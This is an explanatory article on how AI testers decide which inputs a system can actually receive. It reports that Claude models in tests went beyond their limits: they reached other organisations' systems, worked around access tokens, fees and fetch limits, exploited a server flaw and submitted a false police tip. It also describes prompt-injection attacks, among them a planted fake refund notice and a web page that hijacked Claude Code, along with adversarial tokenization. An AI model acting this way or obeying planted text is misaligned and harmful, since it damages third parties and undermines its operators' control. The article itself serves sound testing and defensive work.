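# Reachable and unreachable inputs in AI safety testing and red teaming

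## What it means for a system to be able to receive an input

Safety testing of an AI system consists of giving it inputs and checking whether its behaviour is acceptable. Testers can aim to cover every input the system could in principle take, or try only those it will receive from people and software once it is deployed. Testers who aim to cover everything can spend weeks on failures that hurt nobody because the inputs that cause them never arrive, but those who try only expected inputs can miss a message that an attacker deliberately writes. Engineers in software reliability, computer security and program verification faced this choice long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

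Testers cannot try every possible input to a language model. A model reads text as *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The text it receives is its *prompt*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^10, or 10^50, different prompts of ten tokens, about the length of a short sentence. A machine that tested a billion of them every second would need 10^41 seconds, more than 10^23 times the age of the universe. Ordinary software has the same problem. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) pointed out that any non-trivial program has far more input combinations than anyone can test. They added that an input that works and one that fails may differ by a single bit, so a pass on one input does not guarantee a pass on a similar one.

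Almost all of those 10^50 prompts are gibberish that nobody will ever type. It is more useful to know which of the rest the system can receive, and how often.

### Input space, operational profile, failure region

The *input space* is the set of every input that the system's format allows, whether or not anyone will ever supply it. *STADS* (2018), a statistical treatment of automated testing, counts databases, configuration settings and environment variables as inputs alongside files and messages, because all of them can change what a program does. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) uses "input space" for the smaller set of inputs "that might ever be encountered". This set is closer to the *reachable inputs*, meaning those that can arrive at the component under test from a stated source in a stated deployment.

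For example, an online shop might have a customer-service assistant that is built on a language model and can issue refunds. The assistant reads customers' chat messages and the order records in the shop's database. The shop's software fills in most of each record (order number, price, dates), but one field is a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout. The shop's server rejects chat messages over 2,000 characters and delivery notes over 200.

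In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) model a program as taking a single input and returning a single result. For interactive programs, they treat a whole session, from a clean start, as one long input. Under this model, one input for the shop is a full conversation together with the order record.

The *operational profile* gives each input its probability in actual use. Frankl and colleagues write it as Q(t) for an input t, and the probabilities sum to one over the input space. The sum of Q(t) over the inputs on which the program fails is θ, the chance that a randomly arriving input causes a failure. The chance of N uses without a failure is (1 − θ)^N. If the assistant mishandles one conversation in a thousand, it has about a 37% chance of handling a thousand conversations without a failure.

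The formula assumes that an input always fails or always succeeds. Language models usually choose words with some randomness, so the same prompt may fail on one try in fifty. A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. Multiplying each prompt's Q(t) by this probability accounts for the randomness in the sum.

Failing inputs tend to come in groups. A *failure region* is a set of failing inputs that one fix corrects. Frankl and colleagues prefer this term to "fault" because two teams debugging the same program may make different changes and so count different faults, whereas both can agree on whether the program failed on a given input. The idea suits language models fairly well, since developers can seldom trace a bad answer to a faulty line of code. However, the definition assumes that a fix introduces no new failures, which retraining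 a model doesn't guarantee.

A failure region's *failure rate*, the chance that one input from actual use falls in it, can be very different from its *detection rate*, the chance that one test input falls in it.

### Impossible, blocked, improbable

People call an input "unreachable" for three quite different reasons, and the shop has an example of each.

An input is *impossible* when nothing can produce it. Suppose the vocabulary has a token for "refund" and also tokens for "re" and "fund", but the software that splits text into tokens always uses the single token for the whole word. The model would accept the two-token version, but no typed message or order record can produce it.

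An input is *blocked* when something could produce it but the deployment stops it. For example, a customer can paste 50,000 characters into the delivery note, but the server rejects them.

An input is *improbable* when nothing prevents it from reaching the system but it almost never occurs. An example is a delivery note worded as a notice from the shop's management, announcing that refunds no longer need a check. Perhaps one conversation in a billion includes such a note by accident. Strictly speaking, the input is still reachable, and calling it unreachable relies on an assumption about how people behave.

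Security engineers routinely have to distinguish "impossible" from "blocked". When a component has a known flaw, a supplier may want to tell customers that its product is not affected. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency, lists five standard justifications for that claim. The component may be absent, the flawed code may be absent, the code may be present but never run, or an attacker may be unable to control it. The fifth justification is an "inline mitigation", which means that an attacker can influence the code but another control stops the attack.

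The guide illustrates the last two with EternalBlue, a flaw that attackers reach through particular network ports. If the ports are disabled and the user cannot enable them, the attacker has no control over the vulnerable code. If the ports are enabled but a firewall built into the device blocks access to them, the product has an inline mitigation. The attack fails in both cases, but the second product is protected only while its firewall works, and CISA warns that a mitigation that works in one product may not work in another.

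Claims that an input is impossible also need care. Even for code that never runs, CISA tells suppliers not to assume that execution follows a single path, because an attacker may be able to divert it. CISA's guide also doesn't cover attacks that chain several flaws together, which many real attackers use.

In nuclear engineering, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety guide SSG-88 uses the term "practical elimination" for accident sequences that designers have shown to be either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. Grouping the two is defensible for accidents, because they are not deliberate. It is a poor model for a system that strangers can write to, because they can deliberately choose inputs that would be extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

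### Who supplies the input

The fake management notice appears by accident in one in a billion conversations, so a shop with 10,000 conversations a day would see it about once every 274 years. But a fraudster who has worked out that it produces free refunds will send it deliberately the same day and keep sending it.

Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, described the general problem for cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify users. A hostile opponent can alter messages at will, so the designer is in effect programming a machine that goes wrong "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted this with "Murphy's computer", where errors are random. An operational profile drawn from ordinary customers describes Murphy's computer, because it doesn't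 include an opponent who chooses inputs to cause failures.

It follows that nobody can call an input reachable or unreachable without saying who might send it:

| Input | Ordinary customer | Hostile customer | Intruder who can write to the database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Refund" as two tokens | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Delivery note of 50,000 characters | blocked | blocked | reachable |
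| Fake management notice in a delivery note | improbable | reachable | reachable |

The fake notice also shows why the channel matters. A customer wrote part of the order record, but a tester might reasonably trust it because it looks like the shop's own data. In slides for the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev lists documents, databases and the web among an AI agent's external data sources, and warns that attackers can hijack agents by planting instructions for them.

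*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) shows how a test of an assistant that rates security alerts can respect these limits. The tester first runs a serious alert with no hostile material, to confirm that the assistant recommends escalating it. The tester then puts hostile text somewhere an outsider could feasibly put it, such as a web page, a ticket comment or a log field, and runs the same alert again. Because the assistant's answers vary, the tester repeats the comparison over many trials.

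A *threat model* states who supplies inputs, through what access, with what aim and with how much effort. NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Reliability engineers measure failures against time, but Littlewood and colleagues observed that a system can run indefinitely without a security breach if nobody attacks it. They proposed measuring security by the average effort attackers spend before the next breach, counting their money, time and skill.

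Threat models are often loose in practice. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found that broad targets such as "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones. The broad briefs were meant to produce varied attacks, but some testers with limited time kept returning to one area of risk because failures there were easy to produce.

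### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

Testers want to find failures so that someone can fix them, and to know how often the system will fail in use. Frankl and colleagues call testing for the first goal *debug testing*, in which the tester picks inputs that seem likely to make the system fail. *Operational testing* serves the second goal. The tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile and observes any failures.

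Suppose the shop's assistant has two failure regions. It misreads dates written day-first, which affects one conversation in a thousand, and it obeys fake management notices, which ordinary customers produce in one conversation in a billion. A red team spends a week writing fake notices, and a fifth of its tests succeed. That 20% is a detection rate and does not measure how often customers will have trouble. The team may also never notice the date problem. An operational test of 5,000 typical conversations would encounter the date problem about five times and give a fair estimate of its frequency, but it would almost certainly contain no fake notices.

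One test set seldom serves both goals, because debug testing deliberately distorts the input frequencies and operational testing spends most of its effort on inputs the system handles correctly. A tester who knows the size of the distortion can partly correct for it. Musa and Ackerman describe a project that doubled the pace at which failures appeared by cutting repetitive test cases, so the engineers halved the measured failure rate to predict the rate in the field. A red team can't make this correction because it doesn't know how much its testing distorts the frequencies.

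Given the failure rates and detection rates, one can calculate which approach leaves the system more reliable for the same money. Frankl and colleagues warn that in their analysis they weigh a failure only by how often it occurs and ignore how much damage it does. For the shop, fixing the dates removes nearly all the failures that ordinary customers see, but fixing the fake notices may save more money.

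### Checking a larger set or a smaller one

Testers usually can't list the reachable inputs exactly, so they work with a set that is easier to describe. The meaning of a result then depends on which reachable inputs that set leaves out and which unreachable ones it includes.

An *over-approximation* is a larger set that contains every reachable input. If the system is safe on the whole set, it is safe on the reachable inputs. Suppose the shop's payment software refuses any refund above the price of the order. Then no message can extract more than that price, whatever the assistant says, even if the software's check also covers outputs the assistant would never give. A failure found in the larger set, however, may occur only on unreachable inputs. A researcher who feeds tokens directly to the model may discover that "re" followed by "fund" triggers a free refund. The model does fail on that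 sequence, but no customer can cause the failure.

An *under-approximation* is a smaller set that contains only reachable inputs. Last month's chat logs are an example, as long as the deployment has not changed. Any failure on these inputs is one a customer can cause, but finding no failures does not rule out failures on reachable inputs outside the logs.

The terms over-approximation and under-approximation come from program analysis, where the sets contain states of a program. Möller, O'Hearn and Hoare write in *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* that over-approximation can raise false alarms but misses no bugs, while under-approximation can miss bugs but raises no false alarms. *Calculational Design of [In]Correctness Transformational Program Logics by Abstract Interpretation* (2023) gives an example of a false alarm. A program that computes factorials loops forever when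 given a negative number, so the code after the loop never runs. An analyser working with too large a set of states can still report an error in that code. Under-approximation is therefore the right choice for a tool meant to report only genuine bugs. *Mizzle* (2026), a logic for proving that bugs exist in concurrent programs, adopts this point from earlier work by O'Hearn.

Safety carries over from the larger set only if someone has established it for *all* of that set. Running a million random token strings without a failure tests only a sample of all possible token strings, and that sample may contain hardly any sentences a customer would write.

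Three common ways of looking for failures all work by sampling or searching:

- *Red teaming* is a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, usually by adopting the methods of an adversary; this is roughly the definition that Feffer and colleagues quote from the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked.
- *Fuzzing* is running a system on very many automatically generated or mutated inputs, including some that its developers did not expect.
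- *Adversarial search* is looking for failing inputs by optimisation, or by a person or model that adapts to the system's answers.

Fuzzing does not fit the nested-sets picture. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, define it by a set of inputs that "protrudes" beyond the expected ones, and they note that this set need not contain all the expected inputs. A single fuzzing run can therefore raise alarms about inputs the system never receives and miss failures on inputs it does receive. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021) still recommends fuzzing because programs have enormous input spaces and other tests cover very little of them.

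Adversarial search reaches more of the rare inputs because each answer guides the next attempt. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping some of the successful attacks as regression tests, which testers rerun after every change to check whether old failures have returned. As the collection grows, so does its *coverage*, the share of some list of items (lines of code, kinds of conversation) that the tests have exercised. But *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even highly adaptive testing is finite and reflects the biases of its own procedure. If the shop's red team writes all its attacks in English, the shop will learn very little from a thousand more of them about how the system handles a fake notice in Portuguese.

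## What decides which inputs get through, and how that changes

A customer's message passes through several pieces of software before the shop's assistant reads it, and the assistant's answer passes through several more before any money is transferred. Each piece limits what the next one can receive. A tester who calls an input unreachable should be able to name the piece that blocks it, because a length limit, a filter and a quirk of text encoding stop working under different circumstances.

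### From the text box to the refund

The customer types into a web page, which sends the text to the shop's server. The server's 2,000-character limit blocks long messages. A length check in the page offers little protection, because the page runs on the customer's own computer and anyone with modest skill can bypass it and send a message directly to the server.

This *interface* also determines which parts of a conversation an outsider can write. The shop's customers write only their own turns. A programmer who calls a model through a provider's programming interface can usually write the standing instructions as well, and can invent earlier turns, including the model's. Some providers have also let callers *prefill* the reply, which means writing its first words and having the model continue. This matters for safety because a model that has apparently begun to comply is more likely to carry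 on. Anthropic accepted prefilled replies for years, but its interface rejects them for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, even though the model could still process them.

Many services then run an *input filter*, often a smaller model trained to recognise harmful requests. A filter can only block inputs, it makes mistakes, and it can't catch anything in text it doesn't read. If the shop's filter checks chat messages but not order records, it won't catch a fake management notice in a delivery note. A filter that judges messages one at a time may also miss a request spread over ten harmless-looking messages. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, say that filters have made single-message attacks easier to stop, but that models trained to withstand those attacks remain highly vulnerable to ones that develop over a conversation.

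Next, the *tokeniser* cuts the text into tokens. Most tokenisers start from single bytes or characters and join neighbouring pieces by applying a fixed list of rules in a fixed order. The same text therefore always gives the same tokens, and someone who can only send text cannot produce some token sequences.

Some tokens in a tokeniser's vocabulary are never produced from any text. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo looked for them by turning a token into text, tokenising that text, and checking whether the same token came back. If it doesn't, they call the token unreachable. This can happen when the tokeniser splits text at spaces or punctuation before applying its joining rules, and the split always separates the token's characters. Tokens that hold only part of a character need separate treatment, because they fail this test alone but turn up in ordinary text next to the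 rest of the character.

Land and Bartolo were mainly looking for *under-trained* tokens, which are in the vocabulary but hardly ever occurred in the training text, so the model had little chance to learn what they stand for. The best-known one, "SolidGoldMagikarp", came from a Reddit username that anyone could type, and GPT-3 models that were asked to repeat it answered with unrelated words. An under-trained token can be an impossible input or merely an improbable one, so a tester who finds one that makes a model misbehave should do the round trip before deciding how much to worry.

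The two-token "refund" is one of many impossible *sequences* of ordinary tokens. The word has five gaps between its letters, so it can be split in up to 2^5 = 32 ways, and the tokeniser uses only one. Models understand the unused splits surprisingly well. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng et al., 2025) reports that models given randomly chosen splits kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance across 20 benchmarks. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) found that some unusual splits get harmful requests past a model's refusal training without changing the text.

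Customers can't send those sequences, but the sequences can reach the model in two other ways. Someone who runs the model on their own machine, or uses an interface that accepts token numbers instead of text, can supply any sequence. The model can also produce one itself. It generates its reply one token at a time, so it may output "re" and then "fund", and both become part of the input for the rest of the reply. In the shop's case, the verdict "impossible" therefore applies only to text from outside the model.

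Special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins. If a customer types the characters of such a marker, the tokeniser should treat them as plain text. But it does so only if the shop's programmers have set it up that way, so a forged marker may get through.

The shop's software also puts the message into a longer text that begins with the *system prompt*, the shop's standing instructions to the model. These instructions don't block any input, but they mean the model never receives a customer's message by itself. A tester who sends the model only the message is therefore testing an input this deployment can't produce. Adding the instructions may remove failures found that way and may cause new ones.

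Refusal training keeps nothing out either. It lowers the elicitation probability of a bad answer without changing which prompts can arrive. (Researchers can also put a model into internal states that no prompt produces, which is a different kind of test.)

An *output filter* may check the model's answer before anyone acts on it. This doesn't protect the model, but it serves as an input filter for the shop's payment software, which receives the model's answers as input. A claim that an input is unreachable therefore has to specify which component it can't reach.

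### Text written by strangers

The chain ends with the *tools*, functions the model can call to look up an order or issue a refund. Tools also return text, which goes into the model's prompt alongside the customer's message, usually before anyone has read it.

Suppose the shop gives its assistant a tool that searches product reviews. Before this change, the only free text in a conversation came from the customer in that conversation. With the tool, anyone who can post a review can put text into other people's conversations without passing through the chat window's length limit or filter. This can happen even when the customer asks an ordinary question, such as whether a jacket is waterproof. *Retrieval*, in which software looks up passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt, gives the same access to anyone who can edit the documents.

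Wang and colleagues describe an attack surface for agents that includes images, audio, physical sensors, code and tool output, as well as flaws in the add-on software that connects a model to its tools. There are also more ways to do harm. In their example, an agent may be safe when it saves a sensitive image and when it sends emails, but harmful when it emails the image to the wrong person.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reported a case from September 2026 in which a researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to summarise a web page, and text on the page got the agent to run the attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic responded that the agent was working as designed. The 80% measures how often the attack worked once the agent was reading the hostile page, not how often users encounter such pages. The user's request was ordinary,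 and no set of realistic user requests would have exposed the problem unless someone had also written hostile pages for the agent to read.

### Following inserted text through the model

In conventional software, engineers can use *taint analysis* to check automatically whether untrusted text can do damage. The analysis marks the text where it enters a program and follows it through the code to dangerous operations, such as running a command or querying a database. It can't follow the text through a call to a language model, because no code describes what the model does with it. An analyst then has to assume either that everything in the prompt affects the answer, which overestimates the untrusted text's influence, or that nothing does, which underestimates it.

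*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an intermediate approach called PRISM. Programs usually build a prompt from a template with blanks, or *placeholders*, which they fill in as they run. PRISM gives each placeholder one or more of 25 labels describing what happened to its content. The content may survive word for word, reworded, compressed, or only as a signal such as a score or a yes, or it may leave no trace. The labels also reflect the form of the output, because a shell command gets executed if it appears in a tool call but not if it appears in prose. Two of the researchers derived 15 labels from these distinctions and added ten more after reviewing 200 examples.

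Four of the labels mean that the content did not get through: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability, or refused. PRISM treats a placeholder as unreachable only if all its labels are among those four. Three language models labelled 8,119 placeholder-output pairs from open-source Python programs, and 7% of the pairs met that condition.

The main test used 353 pairs of a placeholder and a dangerous operation, taken from 62 files. Human reviewers judged that in 110 of these pairs, an attacker who controlled the placeholder could affect the operation. F1 in the table below combines the other two columns into a single score.

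| Method | Alarms that were right | Dangerous cases found | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume everything gets through | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask a model to judge from the code (best of four) | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM, with its best model | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

PRISM's rates imply 7 missed cases and 39 false alarms, but the paper's error analysis counts 17 of each. The exact figures are therefore somewhat uncertain, though PRISM's lead over the other methods is large.

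A more serious limit is how the labels were produced. An automated agent guessed a plausible value for each placeholder from the surrounding code and ran the prompt, and the labellers examined the output. An attacker, however, chooses the value, and a model may ignore a placeholder that holds a harmless configuration setting but obey the same placeholder when it holds an instruction. Xu and colleagues claim only that PRISM misses nothing if its labels are right. The reviewers found four of the 30 combinations with the label "ignored" to be dangerous, although some of the four may have had a second label that would still have flagged them. PRISM also counts refusals as unreachable, but a persistent attacker will try to get the model to comply.

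The team also tried to reproduce every closed prompt-injection vulnerability in OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, on two fairly recent models. (*Prompt injection* means planting instructions in text that a model will read.) Six still worked, and PRISM flagged all of them in the old code and none after the fixes. The models' safety training blocked the rest. That protection depends on the model, so some of these vulnerabilities could return if a developer switches to a cheaper one.

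The rates for individual labels may be the most useful result for a tester deciding where to look first. Dangerous combinations made up 7 of the 8 where the model wrote shell commands, 52 of the 61 where it wrote program code, and none of the 11 where it wrote a general summary. PRISM can also slightly reduce the code an engineer has to review when tracing a prompt back to its origins. It removed 23% of the lines in the 14 files where it removed anything, and 1.1% on average across all 295 files.

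### Testing the model or testing the whole system

Researchers on image recognition argued about realistic inputs well before chatbots were common. In their standard experiment, an attacker could change every pixel of a picture by an amount too small to see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), objected that few real attackers are limited to such small changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Papers on defences concentrated on inputs that suited experiments and left out cruder ones that a vandal could supply. Wang and colleagues note that even the narrow pixel problem was still unsolved in 2025 on a standard collection of tiny images.

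Their *Roadmap* applies the same complaint to language models. It distinguishes the *model* (the trained network) from the *product* built on it and from the *system*, which is the product together with its monitoring, staff and users. They want red teams to test products against specific rules, because the right behaviour depends on the use. A tool for novelists may need to write scenes that a children's maths tutor should not. A model that is safe alone can also become dangerous when someone connects it to a payment service. Surveys covering more than 200 safety evaluations found that most tested the model without taking into account where it would run.

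Unlike a model, a provider can watch for patterns of abuse, ban accounts and patch a weakness within days. An attack that needs thousands of undisguised attempts is not very realistic against a hosted model, because the provider would probably notice. Many harmful projects need the model's help over many turns, and for these, catching the user partway may be enough. It isn't enough when a single answer could be catastrophic. A ban also does little to stop someone who can open ten more accounts, so the *Roadmap* calls for research on detecting such users.

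Red teams should test each safeguard separately as well as the complete stack, since a strong safeguard can hide the weakness of another. If a filter and the model's refusal training catch and miss the same requests, the second layer adds no protection.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that define the trained network, removes every layer around the model. Someone who downloads the weights faces no length limit, filter, system prompt or ban. They can prefill the reply and feed in token sequences that no tokeniser would produce. Wang and colleagues accept this and add that anyone with the weights can also *fine-tune* the model (train it a little more on their own examples), and that a few rounds are generally enough to break its safeguards. Tests that use only prompts, however strange, therefore understate what a determined person can do with a published model.

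System-level testing is still useful for a hosted product, where the layers around the model exist and block some inputs. But a developer who plans to release the weights in a year, or who can't rule out their theft, has reason to test the model without those layers now. A component's surroundings can also change without any release or theft. For example, the first Ariane 5 rocket exploded because its engineers had reused a component that worked on a slower rocket.

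### Ariane 501

The European launcher Ariane 5 made its first flight on 4 June 1996, but veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had flown without trouble on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

Two identical units, called inertial reference systems, measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other was a backup. Part of their software aligned the units before launch. On Ariane 4 this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that a crew could restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Crews used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it. The engineers kept it anyway to keep the software common to both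 rockets. The board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

The alignment software converted some numbers from a format with a very wide range to 16-bit integers, which can't exceed 32,767, so a larger value caused an error. The designers analysed every operation that could raise such an error and found seven variables at risk. Because protective code uses up capacity and they had a target of 80% for the computer's maximum workload, they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected, reasoning that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of the three depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity.

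They were right about Ariane 4, whose path kept the value below the limit for as long as the software ran. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. At 36.7 seconds the value exceeded the limit in the standby unit, whose computer shut down as its specification required. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, then sent diagnostic data that the main computer read as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

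The designers had in effect treated an input as impossible, or too improbable to matter, when it was impossible only on Ariane 4. The board found no justification for the choice in the source code and no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three variables. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so a tester working from the specification had no reason to try it.

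The engineers had two good chances to catch the mistake in testing. The supplier tested the reference unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 would demand, but never with the Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable would have exposed the failure. Engineers also ran many simulations of the complete flight with real equipment in the loop, but they used purpose-built software modules in place of both reference units. The original plan included the real units, but the project changed it in 1992. The board accepted the reasons for the change as technically valid but still thought it was a mistake, because testing the actual unit would have been worth some loss of accuracy. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

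The standby unit didn't help because it ran the same software and received the same input. The board blamed the Ariane programme's habit of preparing only for random hardware faults, against which a spare works very well. Similarly, the *Roadmap*'s filter adds no protection when it misses the same requests as the model.

In *Ariane 501* (1996), its summary of the inquiry board's findings, ESA conceded that the tests had not been representative enough. It promised to run real trajectories on the unit's electronics and to use real equipment in system tests wherever possible. But preflight reviews had dealt with thousands of potential problems, and the board called errors of this type hard to spot.

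### Declared limits

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board also noticed that the unit's specification never stated the restrictions its design imposed. The board wanted to make such a statement mandatory for every mission-critical device. If the specification had given the highest horizontal velocity the alignment software could handle, someone could have compared that figure with Ariane 5's flight plan.

Makers of automated driving systems write this kind of declaration when they specify an *operational design domain*, which the engineering standard SAE J3016 defines as the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A maker might declare that a system is for motorways in dry weather. Testers then know which conditions to cover, and buyers know that the system isn't meant for snow.

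However, the declaration alone doesn't block driving in snow. The car has to detect that the weather has turned and then stop or hand over to the driver. If detection fails, the car drives in snow, where nobody has tested it. Similarly, an AI developer can write "not intended for medical advice" in a manual, but patients will keep asking about their medicines unless something enforces that limit.

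ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, for example when a camera works but the software fails to recognise a pedestrian in a costume. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can address a known hazardous scenario by improving the system or restricting the conditions it operates in. They can't write tests for *unknown hazardous* scenarios because nobody has thought of them. Instead, they look for them with long drives on real roads and simulations that vary conditions at random, and try to show that the remaining risk is acceptably small.

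Ariane 501 doesn't fit this scheme well, because the project knew the trajectory in detail but didn't know it was hazardous. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but leaves deliberate attacks to a separate cybersecurity standard. A language model that strangers can write to needs both this analysis and a cybersecurity analysis for the same inputs.

### Models under test on real websites

Testers also judge what their own test environments allow a model's actions to reach. In 2026, several of those judgements turned out to be wrong.

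Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have been online, and found three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It had twice misjudged what Claude could reach, first when running the tests and again when deciding which ones to search.

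Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or a fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their own page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

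Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a Philadelphia police form for tips. The model submitted a false tip, which the website marked as spam. The instructions had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions".

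Unlike in the misconfiguration, where the testers relied on a barrier that didn't exist, here they had opened the internet on purpose and relied on a list of forbidden actions that had a gap. Pages drawn at random from the web will eventually include one where a made-up answer matters to somebody.

Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal, and Fortune quotes it as attributing most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A limit on a fetching tool stops a program that tries the forbidden address once and gives up, but it is less effective against a model that looks for another way to reach it, even when no outside attacker is involved.

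It is hard to say how often this happens. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of test runs affected. A rate is available for one related test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate comes from a single exercise that invited aggressive behaviour, so it is no guide to ordinary use.

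Anthropic has since cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring works. Rijo reports that the new tooling blocked every case in the October report, but those cases only cover routes the company already knew about, and a persistent model may find others. Cutting access is more reliable, but it makes it harder to test how Claude behaves on real websites, where customers use it.

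### When to reopen the question

A verdict of "unreachable" is easier to revisit if someone has written down what it rests on. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended giving the documents that justify a design the same attention as the code, and making every restriction on a piece of equipment explicit to its reviewers. For the shop, such a record might look like this:

| Input judged unreachable | What the verdict rests on | Event that reopens it |
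| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions from people who aren't customers | The assistant reads only chats and order records | A new tool searches product reviews |
| Hostile delivery notes | Only business clients known to the shop have accounts | The shop lets anyone sign up |
| "Refund" as two tokens | All outside text goes through the tokeniser | The developer publishes the weights |
| Delivery note of 50,000 characters | The server rejects notes over 200 | Another company reuses the assistant without that server |

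None of these four events changes the assistant, so a team that retests only when the model changes would miss them all. A new model is also a reason to retest, as the OpenClaw vulnerabilities showed, and so is a new tokeniser or a loosened filter. Real traffic can drift without the shop changing anything, so an improbable input can become common.

Reuse is probably the easiest to overlook, because a record of trouble-free service looks like evidence of safety. The people who know a component's limits often don't know where it will be used next. After the Ariane 501 failure, ESA undertook to improve communication between equipment makers and the system's designers. The makers would tell the designers how their units behave, including when they fail, and the designers would tell the makers how the rocket would use those units in flight.

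## Proving that a bad state cannot be reached

For some systems, engineers can prove that no input in a stated set leads to a particular bad outcome, instead of only testing a sample of inputs. They usually do this with *reachability analysis*, which means working out which states the system can get into. A *state* is everything about the system that affects what it can do next.

### Start set, transition rule, forbidden set

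A reachability analysis needs a *start set* (the states in which the system may begin), a *transition rule* (which states can follow each state) and a *forbidden set* (the states it must never enter). Suppose the shop's order software records whether each order is open or closed and how many refunds the shop has paid on it. An order starts open with no refunds. The software pays a refund only on an open order, and then closes the order. Staff can reopen a closed order to arrange an exchange. The forbidden states are those with two or more refunds.

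*Forward* analysis begins with the start set and keeps adding the states that can follow. From "open, no refunds" the order can move to "closed, one refund", then to "open, one refund" when someone reopens it, and then to "closed, two refunds", which is forbidden. A tester can follow this path to cause the failure by getting a refund, having the order reopened and asking for another.

Suppose the shop removes the option to reopen orders. Forward analysis finds two states, "open, no refunds" and "closed, one refund", and then no new ones. This proves that no sequence of requests, however long, produces a second refund. Testing every sequence of ten requests would not rule out a second refund on the eleventh.

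*Backward* analysis begins with the forbidden set and keeps adding states that can lead to it. An order can receive a second refund only from the state "open, one refund", and nothing leads to that state if orders cannot be reopened. The set therefore never includes the start state, so the shop is safe. Backward analysis can be quicker when few states lead to failure, but it may examine dangerous states that nothing can produce, such as "open, one refund", whereas forward analysis examines harmless states.

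### Assertions as reachability questions

Programmers often write *assertions*, which are conditions that should hold at a particular line, such as "the refund is no larger than the price". A tool can rewrite each assertion as a branch that jumps to a line labelled ERROR if the condition is false. An input then violates the assertion exactly when it takes the program to the ERROR line, so checking assertions is a reachability question.

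A similar rewriting shows that no procedure can answer this question for all programs. If we add an ERROR line after the last instruction of a program that has none, the program reaches that line exactly when it finishes. A procedure that decided reachability for every program would therefore also decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

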